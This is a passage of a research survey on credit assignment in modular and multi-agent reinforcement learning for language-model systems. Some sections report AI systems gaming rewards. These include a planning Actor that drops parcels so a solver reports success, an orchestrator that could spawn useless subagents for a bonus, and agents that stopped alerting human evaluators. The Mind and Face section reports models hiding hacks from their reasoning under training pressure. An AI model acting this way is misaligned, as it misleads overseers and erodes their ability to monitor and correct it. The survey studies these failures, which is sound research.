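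Zhang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the training formula, which divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If a success is worth 1, each turn receives 0.5 in a two-turn conversation and 0.2 in a five-turn one. Training therefore reinforces short successful conversations more strongly, and a blank reply helps keep a conversation short. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns.

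According to the paper, the shorter of two failed conversations is penalised less, but its formula does the opposite. If a failure is worth −1, each turn receives −0.5 in the short conversation and −0.2 in the long one. The division therefore favours short conversations among successes and long ones among failures, so its overall effect depends on how often the agents succeed.

Their revised method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds credit for messages that influence the next one, using an approximation of Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a reward for restarting if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely, or an incorrect one less likely. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests:

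| Model size | Single agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Shared-reward training improved the pair's average score, but a single trained agent still did better. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter pair fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training, a difference of only three problems out of 500. The collapse of the pair's reward to zero after about 150 steps was a clearer sign of trouble. With Dr. MAMR, training remained stable and both agents' influence grew.

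Each change improved the score on a set of olympiad problems. The full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% with the division restored, 45.3% without the credit for influence and 50.6% without restarts. Rewarding influence carries a risk, though, because a wrong calculation that the other agent copies is also influential. When a separate model was used to score the quality of each turn, training collapsed within about 30 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

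### A larger team that learned to cooperate

A shared reward does not always make agents lazy. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, who share files and a message board. Every agent receives the same credit for the company's result, with no estimate of individual contributions.

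Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%.

The difference from ReMA may come from the tasks. Each run in Zarov and colleagues' study had a time limit, so agents working in parallel could earn more before it ended. In ReMA, the planning agent could do all the calculations itself without losing any reward. Zarov and colleagues also penalised the chief executive's team for leaving positions unfilled, so the number of agents it used did not depend on the shared result alone.

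The study doesn't show that every specialist did its share of the work. On long tasks, the amount of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. Many of those tasks had a fixed goal, which limits how much code a team needs. But Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that equal credit can overestimate or underestimate an agent's contribution and makes the training signal noisy. They needed large batches of examples to compensate, and they don't know whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

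The chief executive also chose the specialists' roles, so a rising score doesn't show whether modules would keep to jobs a designer gave them. The reward also didn't cover everything the designers might want from the team. In a simulated cyberattack, the agents consistently refused to take part, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they did not test that explanation.

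## How can each module's reward be made to serve the whole system?

A shared reward gives every module the right goal but little information about its own contribution. Hand-written local rewards give clearer feedback but may measure the wrong thing, so researchers have looked for local rewards that reflect each module's contribution and still serve the whole system.

A module's local reward is aligned with the global reward if, when the other modules stay the same, whatever raises the module's own score also raises the system's. This is always true of a shared reward, but not of the battery module's reward at the depot, where staying put raises the module's own return but lowers the robot's total.

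### Difference rewards and Shapley values

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the difference reward for large groups of learners. Each module receives the system's score minus the score the system would have had without that module:

$$D_i = G(\text{all modules}) - G(\text{all modules except } i)$$

The second term is calculated without the module, so the module can't influence it. Any change in the module's behaviour changes its difference reward by exactly as much as the global reward, so the two are aligned. The subtraction also removes credit for other modules' work, so the module receives nothing if the system would have succeeded without it.

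Suppose the delivery robot has two navigation modules. Module A uses the cameras and module B uses satellite positioning. The robot scores 10 with both, 10 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 0 with neither. A's difference reward is 10 − 2 = 8, and B's is 10 − 10 = 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole score instead. If the modules join the system one at a time, a module's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Suppose that when A joins first, it adds 10 and B then adds nothing, but when B joins first, it adds 2 and A then adds 8.

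| | Module A | Module B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley value | (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 | 10 |

Shapley values are a fair way to divide the system's score, because they add up to it and give B some credit for what it could do if A were missing. But they aren't always aligned with the system's score. Suppose a change to A raises the robot's score with A alone from 10 to 13 but lowers its score with both modules from 10 to 9. A's Shapley value rises from 9 to 10, the average of 13 and 7, although the robot now does worse. A's difference reward falls from 8 to 7.

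Difference rewards don't work well for backup modules. If module B is the backup for module A, B can deteriorate badly without losing any reward, as long as A keeps working and B doesn't interfere with it. To keep the backup reliable, designers need a global reward that covers times when A fails.

Shapley values also take far more computation. With ten modules, difference rewards need 11 scores, one for the full system and one with each module removed. Exact Shapley values need a score for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. Both methods require the designers to decide what "without a module" means, since a robot can't drive without a controller.

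### Learning a local reward for each component

Many language-model systems contain parts that can't learn end-to-end, such as written instructions, search tools and settings with only a few possible values. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, trained a separate local reward for each component of such systems. A language model reads the component's input and output and predicts a score. The goal is for this score to rank outputs in the same order as their effect on the whole system:

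$$r_k(x, y^+) \ge r_k(x, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-]$$

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are two possible outputs of component k for the input x, r is that component's local reward and R is the global reward. To get training examples, the method runs the system up to component k and generates two different outputs from that component. It then runs the rest of the system several times from each output and trains the local reward to prefer the one with the better average result.

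A local reward can become outdated when another component changes. Suppose a search component gets a higher reward for finding ten documents than three, and engineers then replace the component that reads them with a model that handles long texts poorly. The local reward still favours ten documents, even though three would now work better. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and uses them to update the local rewards.

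The method improves one randomly chosen component at a time, with a technique suited to that component. It tries several versions of written instructions and keeps the one with the highest average local reward, and it uses reinforcement learning for trainable models. It accepts a change only if the whole system also does better on a small set of test cases.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with its own measure of success:

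| System's task | Before optimisation | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical data | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Combining facts from several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best alternative, but for two of the tasks it doesn't compare Optimas with the highest other score in its results. If the highest other score is used for every task, the average gain is about 10.6%. Optimas needed about 710 runs of the whole system on average, slightly fewer than the 790 and 800 that two rival methods needed.

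The learned rewards are only partly aligned. On average, they scored the better of two outputs higher 78% of the time, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. GPT-4o did no better than chance when asked to judge the outputs after seeing 20 examples. When Wu and colleagues optimised a component with local rewards of varying accuracy, the more accurate rewards usually led to a better system. But a component trained hard enough on a reward with a 22% error rate could learn to exploit the errors, so the final check on the whole system is important.

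A local reward that was perfectly aligned with the global reward would still reproduce its faults. In the task that combines facts from several documents, the global score measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference, so extra words lower it. After training, the local reward gave higher scores to short answers, and the component's optimised instructions then included a requirement to keep answers short. That may be harmless in this task, but it would serve a user who wanted an explanation less well.

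Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. A joint change to two components might still help, so the system can get stuck in a coordination failure.

### Running the system without one agent

When the system can run again without a module, nobody needs to train a model to predict the module's contribution. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this approach for a planner that sends questions to workers, which search the web or run code. After each attempt, the method hides one worker's report and lets the system answer again:

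$$\text{credit}_m = R(\text{all reports}) - R(\text{all reports except } m\text{'s})$$

A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A worker therefore earns 1 if its report was needed for a correct answer, 0 if the report made no difference and −1 if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The planner earns a share of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. All the agents also receive the shared reward for a correct answer and a small reward for using their tools properly.

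The paper calls this Shapley credit, but it makes only one comparison per worker, so it is really a difference reward. It would give module B 0 in the navigation example, where the Shapley value is 1. To find out which part of the credit mattered, the researchers tested four versions on questions that require several facts:

| Credit added to the shared reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
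| For the planner | 47.6% |
| For the workers | 48.0% |
| For both | 50.8% |

The two kinds of credit appear to help more together than their separate effects suggest. But the test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the full gain is seven or eight questions. On three other sets of questions, the full method beat the shared reward by between 0.2 and 2.1 points, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

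Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. But the trained system used less compute per question, generating about 8,300 tokens instead of 9,100. Only 13% of its workers' reports turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The rest made no difference, so their workers received no credit.

A flawed global reward can lead to unfair blame, as in one example where the system was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not exist yet, so the system answered that there was no formal party. Without this report, the system answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents the worker as harmful, even though its report was historically accurate.

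The planner could also inflate its own credit, because it writes the final answer both with and without the hidden report and can therefore influence both terms of the subtraction. If it avoids working anything out before it consults the workers, it is more likely to fail when a report is missing. Its workers would then look more valuable, and its own credit would rise. This is only a prediction, but it shows why a module must not be able to affect the run used for comparison.

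*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a simpler pair of agents. A Thinker writes out its reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's result in a separate attempt alone. Because the Thinker doesn't influence that attempt, the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's training. It can make training less noisy, but only if the Solver's result alone predicts the pair's result well enough.

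The researchers couldn't remove the Solver in the same way, because there would then be no answer. Instead, they based its reward on a mixture of the pair's result and the Solver's result when working alone.

On the main mathematics test, the method beat a shared reward with all four models tested, by between 1.0 and 2.2 points. Across all the tests with the same training algorithm, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. With another algorithm and two models, it did better in four of ten comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. Each result comes from a single run, and the method benefited from extra attempts by the Solver, so the case for it is weak outside the main test.

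Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent with a higher share of the ratings gets more of the credit for a correct answer and more of the blame for a wrong one. Claiming a large contribution therefore benefits an agent whose pair usually succeeds, which could encourage the same kind of exaggeration as bidding in an auction. The researchers limited this risk by keeping the adjustment small relative to the reward for the correct answer. The results were again mixed.

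Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, compared results with and without a planner's reasoning. A frozen module, called the executor, wrote the final answer or program, and only the planner learned. Half of the planner's reward depended on whether the executor succeeded. The other half was

$$\text{quality of the reasoning} \times (\text{success rate with it} - \text{success rate without it})$$

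A separate model judged the quality. With three different models, this reward raised average scores by 2.0 to 2.6 points more than a reward for success alone on programming tests, and by 0.8 to 4.5 points more on mathematics tests. The comparison introduced the quality score and the measured benefit at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Multiplying the two also penalizes high-quality reasoning more than poor reasoning when the reasoning does harm. If the success rate falls by 0.5, reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.45, while reasoning with a score of 0.2 receives a penalty of only 0.1. This might usefully discourage convincing but misleading plans, but it also means that a planner whose advice is harmful can reduce its penalty by writing lower-quality reasoning.

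### Separating a planner's decisions

A planner may make several decisions before the system produces a result, and any of them could cause a failure. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a planner that first divides a task into subtasks, then chooses how workers should handle each one, for example by working alone, combining several answers or debating. A separate component picks the workers, which don't learn.

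One method, conditional credit, scores a planner's working plan while holding its division of the task fixed. For each task, the planner tries several divisions and several working plans for each division. A plan's credit is its result minus the average result of all plans with the same division. A division's credit is the average result of its plans minus the average for all divisions.

Suppose the planner tries two divisions with two plans each. With the first division, one plan succeeds and the other fails, for an average of 0.5. With the second, both plans fail, so the average across all four plans is 0.25. The first division earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the second earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The successful plan earns 0.5, and the failed plan with the same division earns −0.5. The two plans for the second division earn 0, since there is no evidence that either was better.

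Wu and Lu tested several versions on eight sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and travel planning:

| Version of the planner | Average score | Worker calls |
|---|---|---|
| Makes both decisions at once, one shared result | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Makes them separately, with information about the workers | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| Conditional credit added | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| Penalty for worker calls added | 51.5 | 5.35 |
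| Learned division, one worker per subtask | 50.4 | 1.68 |

Conditional credit produced the largest single gain. It required no extra training runs, since every trained version had the same number, but the planner had to use them to try fewer ways of dividing tasks. The last row suggests that most of the benefit came from dividing tasks well. The more elaborate working plans added only 1.1 points and needed about three times as many worker calls.

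The penalty for worker calls multiplies a successful plan's reward by a number that shrinks with each call. A failed plan earns nothing, so the planner can't raise its reward by making fewer calls and getting the answer wrong. But the method separates credit only among the planner's own decisions, so the planner still loses reward when a worker makes a mistake on a well-planned subtask.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

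Moonshot AI avoided having to divide credit among agents by training only one of them. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a language model that acts as an orchestrator and can create subagents to work on parts of a task at the same time. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and their answers counted as part of the orchestrator's environment, like web search results.

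The orchestrator still had to learn when to delegate. With a reward for the final result alone, it could settle into doing everything itself, a problem that the report calls serial collapse. The Kimi team therefore added a bonus for creating subagents. This invited reward hacking, because the orchestrator could earn the bonus by creating many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. A second bonus, for the share of subtasks that the subagents completed, was meant to discourage this:

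$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{performance}}$$

The second bonus also has a loophole: an orchestrator can assign very easy subtasks that subagents always complete, much as a manager that shares its worker's reward can set trivial subgoals. The team closed both loopholes by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The bonuses encouraged the orchestrator to try delegating early on, but by the end its reward depended only on the quality of the result.

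The team also limited the time a task could take, counting the longest-running subagent at each stage:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to hand out 18 steps of work to three subagents. If they take 10, 4 and 4 steps, the stage counts as 11 steps, which is the orchestrator's one plus the slowest subagent's 10. If they take 6 each, it counts as 7. The limit therefore rewards dividing the work evenly. But it does little to discourage useless subagents that finish quickly, because they don't make the stage longer.

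| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard questions that require web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts from the web | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the subagents also cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5. But part of the gain on BrowseComp probably comes from giving each subagent a fresh, short record to work from. A single agent that discarded its old records when they grew too long scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the version with subagents.

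These results show that the trained system works well, but not how much the bonuses contributed, because the comparison is between one agent and many, not between training with and without the bonuses. Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning to work better with the orchestrator. In the robot arms that planned with images, most of the gain in completed tasks came from retraining the controller, the module that followed the plans.

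### Contracts between modules

In some systems, engineers can state exactly what each module must do. They might require the delivery robot's perception module to place every obstacle within 20 centimetres of its true position. The planner's contract could then assume this accuracy and guarantee that the robot will stay half a metre from real obstacles.

In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) trained modules to keep such contracts. One of their examples is a grid of nine road junctions, each with its own traffic-light controller. Each controller must keep the queue at every one of its lights to at most 20 cars for 100 time steps, assuming its neighbours do the same.

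This reasoning can be circular. If every junction is already congested, no controller's assumption holds, so all of them satisfy their contracts without clearing any traffic. Starting with every queue short enough avoids this, provided each controller can keep its own queues short for one more step whenever its neighbours' queues are short. All the queues then stay short at every later step.

Since the real controllers don't always succeed, the method works with probabilities. Each module trains against an imaginary opponent that makes its neighbours behave as badly as their contracts allow. This gives a worst-case probability that the module will keep its own contract. For two modules, Kazemi and colleagues prove that

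$$P(\text{both contracts kept}) \ge p_1 \times p_2$$

and state that the result extends to larger networks. A module that improves its own worst case therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the whole system.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of modules grows. If each of nine controllers has a worst-case probability of 95%, the guaranteed minimum for the whole grid is 63%. To guarantee 95% for the grid, each controller needs about 99.4%. The true probability may be much higher, because neighbours rarely all behave in the worst possible way at once.

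Training was quick in the examples Kazemi and colleagues tried. On a laptop, it took 100 minutes for the traffic lights and 10 minutes for the heating in a ring of 16 rooms. It helped that the modules were identical, so the researchers could train one and copy it. The modules also needed little communication. Each junction only had to send its neighbours a signal showing whether it had fewer than 10 cars waiting, between 10 and 20, or more.

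A contract covers only what engineers write into it. The traffic-light controllers, for instance, have no incentive to shorten a queue from 19 cars to 5, because both lengths meet the requirement. Contracts therefore suit safety limits better than goals such as answering questions well, where it is hard to specify what each module must contribute.

### Is detailed credit worth the cost?

*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* uses difference rewards between robots but not within each robot. The robots collect items in a shared space and have to avoid collisions. If each robot counted only its own time, it might save a few seconds by holding up several others. Each robot therefore gets an approximate difference reward, which it can estimate without communicating, by timing how long it spends avoiding a collision and how long it is then free to work.

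Inside each robot, eight learning processes all receive that same reward, with "no attempt at credit assignment". Each process only has to detect whether another robot is dangerously close in its direction. The eight processes therefore store two situations each, or 16 in total, whereas a single learner would need to store all 256 combinations. Despite the equal credit, the modular robots performed about as well as robots with the single learner. Detailed credit may be unnecessary here because the processes are so simple and the robot combines all their preferences in every movement.

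Equal credit also worked in the simulated company that Zarov and colleagues trained, though only with large batches of examples. It therefore avoids extra comparisons but may require more training data.

Assigning credit to individual messages would be even more precise, but few researchers have tried it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classified 84 works up to May 2026 and found only one that estimated what would have happened without a particular message.

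More data or more precise credit would not prevent role drift. The Decomposer that wrote answers into its questions did raise the system's score, so a difference reward would have encouraged it to continue. Designers who care how the modules divide the work have to include that division in the global reward or enforce it separately, as Role Anchor does.

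## Should the modules share weights?

A reward meant for one module can change the others if they run on the same network. Modules can be separate networks, like the Decomposer and its much smaller Solver, or one network in several roles, like the chief executive and the specialists in the simulated company. Many systems fall in between, with a large shared part, called the backbone, and a small part for each role, called a head.

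Suppose one language model on the delivery robot both plans routes and writes messages to customers. Engineers reward it for short messages, and training adjusts its weights to produce them. Those weights also produce the route plans, so the plans may get shorter too and leave out a turn. If the planner were a separate model, training on messages would not change its weights.

Sharing weights also complicates the perfect-module test. A module is perfect when no change to its own weights would raise its score, but modules that share every weight have none of their own. Training settles where the roles' updates to the weights cancel out, even though each role might still improve at another's expense. The roles can therefore lower each other's scores even if their rewards are compatible. For example, a short message doesn't require a bad route, but the network might need to be larger to produce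 both short messages and good routes.

### When gradients conflict

The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, which makes their inner product negative:

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

Suppose the robot's model has only two weights. The gradient is (3, 0) for the route score and (−1, 1) for the message score, so the inner product is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3. If training adds the two gradients, it moves the weights in the direction (2, 1). With a step size of 0.01, the route score rises by about 0.01 × (3 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 0.06, while the message score changes by 0.01 × (−1 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −0.01, even though the update included the message score's gradient.

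A method called gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that works against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

The route gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5), and the same treatment changes the message gradient to (0, 1). Their sum is (1.5, 2.5). With the same step size, the update now raises the route score by 0.045 and the message score by 0.01.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, studied these conflicts in two language models that learned both mathematics and general chat. The mathematics reward was for correct answers, and the chat reward came from another model's ratings. The "modular" in the title refers to blocks of a network, such as a single attention layer, and these blocks have no rewards of their own. The researchers applied surgery either to the whole network's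 gradient at once or to each block separately. They then averaged scores over tests of mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge and reasoning:

| Training method | Llama, 8 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 27.9 | 39.7 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| Both together, gradients added | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Both together, surgery on the whole network | 30.1 | 44.2 |
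| Both together, surgery on each block | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Surgery on each block separately gained 4.3 and 4.5 points over adding the gradients, but surgery on the whole network gained nearly as much. Cai and colleagues argue that whole-network surgery can be too conservative, because a conflict in one block alters the update to blocks where the gradients agree. The case for block-by-block surgery was stronger when they added instruction following as a third training task, with a score of 32.6 on Llama compared with 30.3 for whole-network surgery.

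On Llama, surgery on each block raised the chat average from 23.4 to 32.8 but lowered the mathematics score slightly, from 34.1 to 33.5. Surgery therefore produced a better compromise between the tasks but didn't remove the competition between them.

Training on one task at a time avoids conflicting updates, but training on the second task can overwrite what the model learned from the first. When Llama learned chat and then mathematics, its average chat score ended at −0.1, compared with 31.0 when it learned mathematics first. The first task can also limit how well the model learns the second. Qwen scored 9.6 points lower on chat when it learned mathematics first than when it learned only chat. Cai and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which means it explores less when training on the second task.

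### Blocking gradients in one direction

Engineers can also let one part of a network use another part's results without changing that part's weights. In robots that pair a language model with a fast controller, the language model has already been trained on huge amounts of text and images, while the controller starts with random weights. If the two are trained end to end, early updates from the controller can damage what the language model has learned.

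In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues demonstrated this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. When told to put a spoon in a bin, a robot trained end-to-end picked up a piece of trash instead. The obvious remedy, freezing the language model, scored 0%. The language model had never learned from robot data, so its description of a scene lacked information the controller needed.

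Their solution blocks the controller's gradient at the point where it would enter the language model. The controller still reads the language model's internal signals, but training treats those signals as fixed numbers. *FineART* (2026), which describes another robot model, derives the result:

$$\nabla_{\theta_{\text{language}}} L_{\text{controller}} = 0$$

The controller's error L therefore has no direct effect on the language model's weights θ. The language model still has to learn about robots, so it gets its own task of predicting the robot's movements as a sequence of symbols. The robot doesn't use these predictions while operating, because generating them is slow. Driess and colleagues stress that blocking the gradient only makes sense if the language model has such a task. They replaced end-to-end training with a local objective chosen to teach the language model what the controller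 needs.

In a table-clearing test, the earlier end-to-end model needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to perform similarly. The new method also followed instructions better. On a public set of tabletop tasks, however, the new method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and the earlier model 0.49 ± 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

Mixing ordinary image and text data into the training also protected the language model. The robot could then follow instructions well even without blocking, though it completed fewer tasks in one comparison. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, provides some independent support for blocking. It found that training the language model on the controller's error made the language model's internal signals less reliable.

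This damage seems to come mostly from timing. A well-trained controller would send back more useful corrections, but by the time the controller is trained, the language model may already have lost some of its knowledge. The damage is therefore weak evidence that language and movement have incompatible objectives.

### When one kind of training helps another

Shared weights can also spread improvements. The developers of *Kimi K2.5*, whose orchestrator learned to delegate to frozen subagents, trained the underlying model on both text and images. After reinforcement learning on tasks that required looking at images, it did better on tests that contained only text:

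| Text test | Before image training | After image training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2, questions about long documents | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The Kimi team thinks reading charts and counting objects made the model better at extracting structured information from text. The table doesn't compare this training with the same amount of extra training on text, so some of the gain may have come from more practice at reasoning in general. But image training did not damage these text skills.

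Sharing may work better when both kinds of data are present from the start. The team compared several schedules for the earlier stage of training, keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed. A model that received 10% image data throughout scored 45.5 on text knowledge and 25.8 on image knowledge. A model that received images only in the last fifth of training, when they made up half the data, scored 43.1 and 24.2. The robot controller was also added late, which may partly explain why it caused so much trouble.

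### Do separate models leave more room for reward hacking?

The network's other roles may also limit how far one role can exploit its reward. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues this for a system that translates planning problems from plain English into a formal language so that a standard search program, the solver, can find a plan. During training, the only outside feedback is whether the solver succeeds and, if not, what went wrong.

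This feedback can lead to reward hacking because the system can make the problem easier while translating it. Suppose the English text describes a robot that must deliver three parcels, but the translation includes only two. The solver finds a plan and reports success, although the plan leaves one parcel undelivered.

A single language model plays three roles in this system. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs failed translations in up to five steps. The roles share about 95% of the weights, and each has a head with about 1.67%. The Judge learns from the solver's results, while the Actor and Editor receive these rewards:

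$$R_{\text{Actor}} = b_{\text{first}} + 0.3\,s \qquad\qquad R_{\text{Editor}} = b_{\text{last}} - 0.1\,T$$

Here b is 1 if the solver succeeds on the version of the translation being scored, either the first or the last, and 0 if it fails. The Judge's score s lies between 0 and 1, and T is the number of repairs. The Actor needs its own reward because a good Editor could fix almost any first version, which would otherwise leave the Actor little incentive to write a correct one.

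Their theorem concerns a small training step of fixed length. It considers the part of the Actor's gradient that correct translations don't explain:

$$g_{\text{hack}} = \nabla J_{\text{Actor}} - a\,\nabla C$$

J is the Actor's expected reward, C is the expected rate of correct translations and a is a positive constant. The theorem estimates the largest gain that a step can make along this gradient:

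$$\text{separate models: about } \sigma\sqrt{P} \qquad\qquad \text{shared backbone: at most about } \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

P is the number of weights in a separate Actor, h is the number in the Actor's head, and σ is the typical size of the hacking gradient for one weight. A separate Actor can change all its weights without affecting the other roles. In the shared system, under the theorem, the Actor can change only the weights in its own head, because changing any others would affect the Judge or Editor. If the head contains 1.67% of the weights, the limit is about 7.7 times lower than for a separate Actor.

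The proof assumes that the hacking gradient is random, with no preferred direction, and that every possible change to the backbone affects the Judge or the Editor. Zhang and colleagues give a weaker version for when the second assumption fails. For example, if a tenth of the backbone's directions affected neither role, the advantage would fall from 7.7 times to about 3.

The most doubtful assumption is that a hack must leave the other roles unchanged. Real training adds the roles' gradients together, so it can reinforce a change that helps the Actor a lot and harms the Judge a little, or a hack that benefits several roles. Leaving out a parcel makes the solver more likely to succeed, which helps the Editor as well as the Actor, and the Judge can learn to predict that success. None of their rewards directly measures whether the translation is faithful.

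The full system did cheat less than simpler versions. The table gives averages over four kinds of planning problem:

| Version | Solver succeeded | Succeeded with a faithful translation | Unfaithful share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The Judge seems to be important, but its objective doesn't explain why. Among translations the solver could solve, the Judge gave faithful ones an average score of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48, a difference worth about 0.08 points to the Actor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Judge detects signs of quality beyond solver success. However, a Judge that was perfect at its own objective would score both at 1, because the solver succeeded on both, so the benefit depends on the Judge making errors that favor faithful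 translations.

Only one experiment compared the shared model with three separate ones. It used block-stacking puzzles in which the names of objects and actions had been scrambled. The shared model succeeded on 71.0% of them and the separate models on none. The experiment measured success rather than reward hacking, so it is weaker support for sharing than it appears. If the separate Actor had learned to hack, the solver would have succeeded on the puzzles that the Actor altered. The score of zero suggests that the separate models had failed to learn the task.

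The zero may also depend on details of the setup. An Actor and Editor without a Judge also scored zero in the same experiment, but elsewhere in the paper a version without the Judge produced faithful translations for 13% of these puzzles. A fair test of the theorem would train shared and separate models to a similar success rate and then compare how often they cheat.

### Mind and Face

Separate models can be useful when designers want a penalty to affect only one role. Many language models write out their reasoning before giving a final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) reports two ways that penalising something in the output can change the reasoning, even when the training is supposed to leave the reasoning alone.

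If a model uses the same weights to produce its reasoning and its output, learning to avoid a subject in its output may lead it to avoid that subject in its reasoning as well.

The second is through the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's model earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 4 if its message to the customer mentions driving over a flower bed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the reasoning and the message the same credit, so both get 6 points when the message mentions the flower bed and 10 when it doesn't. The message is less likely to mention the flower bed if the reasoning leaves it out, so training favours reasoning that does, even though the penalty applied only to the message.

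Drori and colleagues closed the first route with a design called Mind and Face, in which one model, the Mind, writes the reasoning and another, the Face, writes the output. The second route stayed open, because the Mind's reward still depended on what the Face wrote. To close it, they applied the penalty only to the output, so in the flower-bed example the Mind would get 10 points and the Face 6.

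These remedies were tested on factoring the derivatives of polynomials, answering questions that came with hints, and working in a computer terminal over several turns. Using separate models limited how much the penalty changed the reasoning. But in one of the three settings, using both remedies together drove the reward close to zero.

Neither remedy helps if training scores the reasoning directly. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, analyses a small training run to estimate the effect of direct training pressure on a model's reasoning. Hacking-related words fell by 61% while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

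### Do the two findings contradict each other?

The two papers don't contradict each other, because both rely on shared weights carrying one role's training over to the others. Zhang and colleagues want this carryover because they expect the Judge and Editor to restrain the Actor, whereas Drori and colleagues want to prevent it because the penalty is meant only for the output.

The theorem's prediction could hold even for Mind and Face, because a separate Face can use all its weights to get around the output penalty without affecting the Mind. This is the extra room for hacking that the theorem describes. Separating the modules is meant to protect the reasoning, despite this risk.

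The choice therefore depends on whether the other roles' rewards would improve a module or distort it. Sharing is especially risky when one module has to check another. In the planning system, the Actor earns up to 0.3 points from the Judge's score, and every update to the Actor's backbone also changes the Judge, which could make the Judge more generous as a side effect. The Judge keeps learning from the solver's results, which should correct most such errors. A judge that scored something no program could verify, such as the tone of a message, would lack this correction, so giving it its own weights would be safer.

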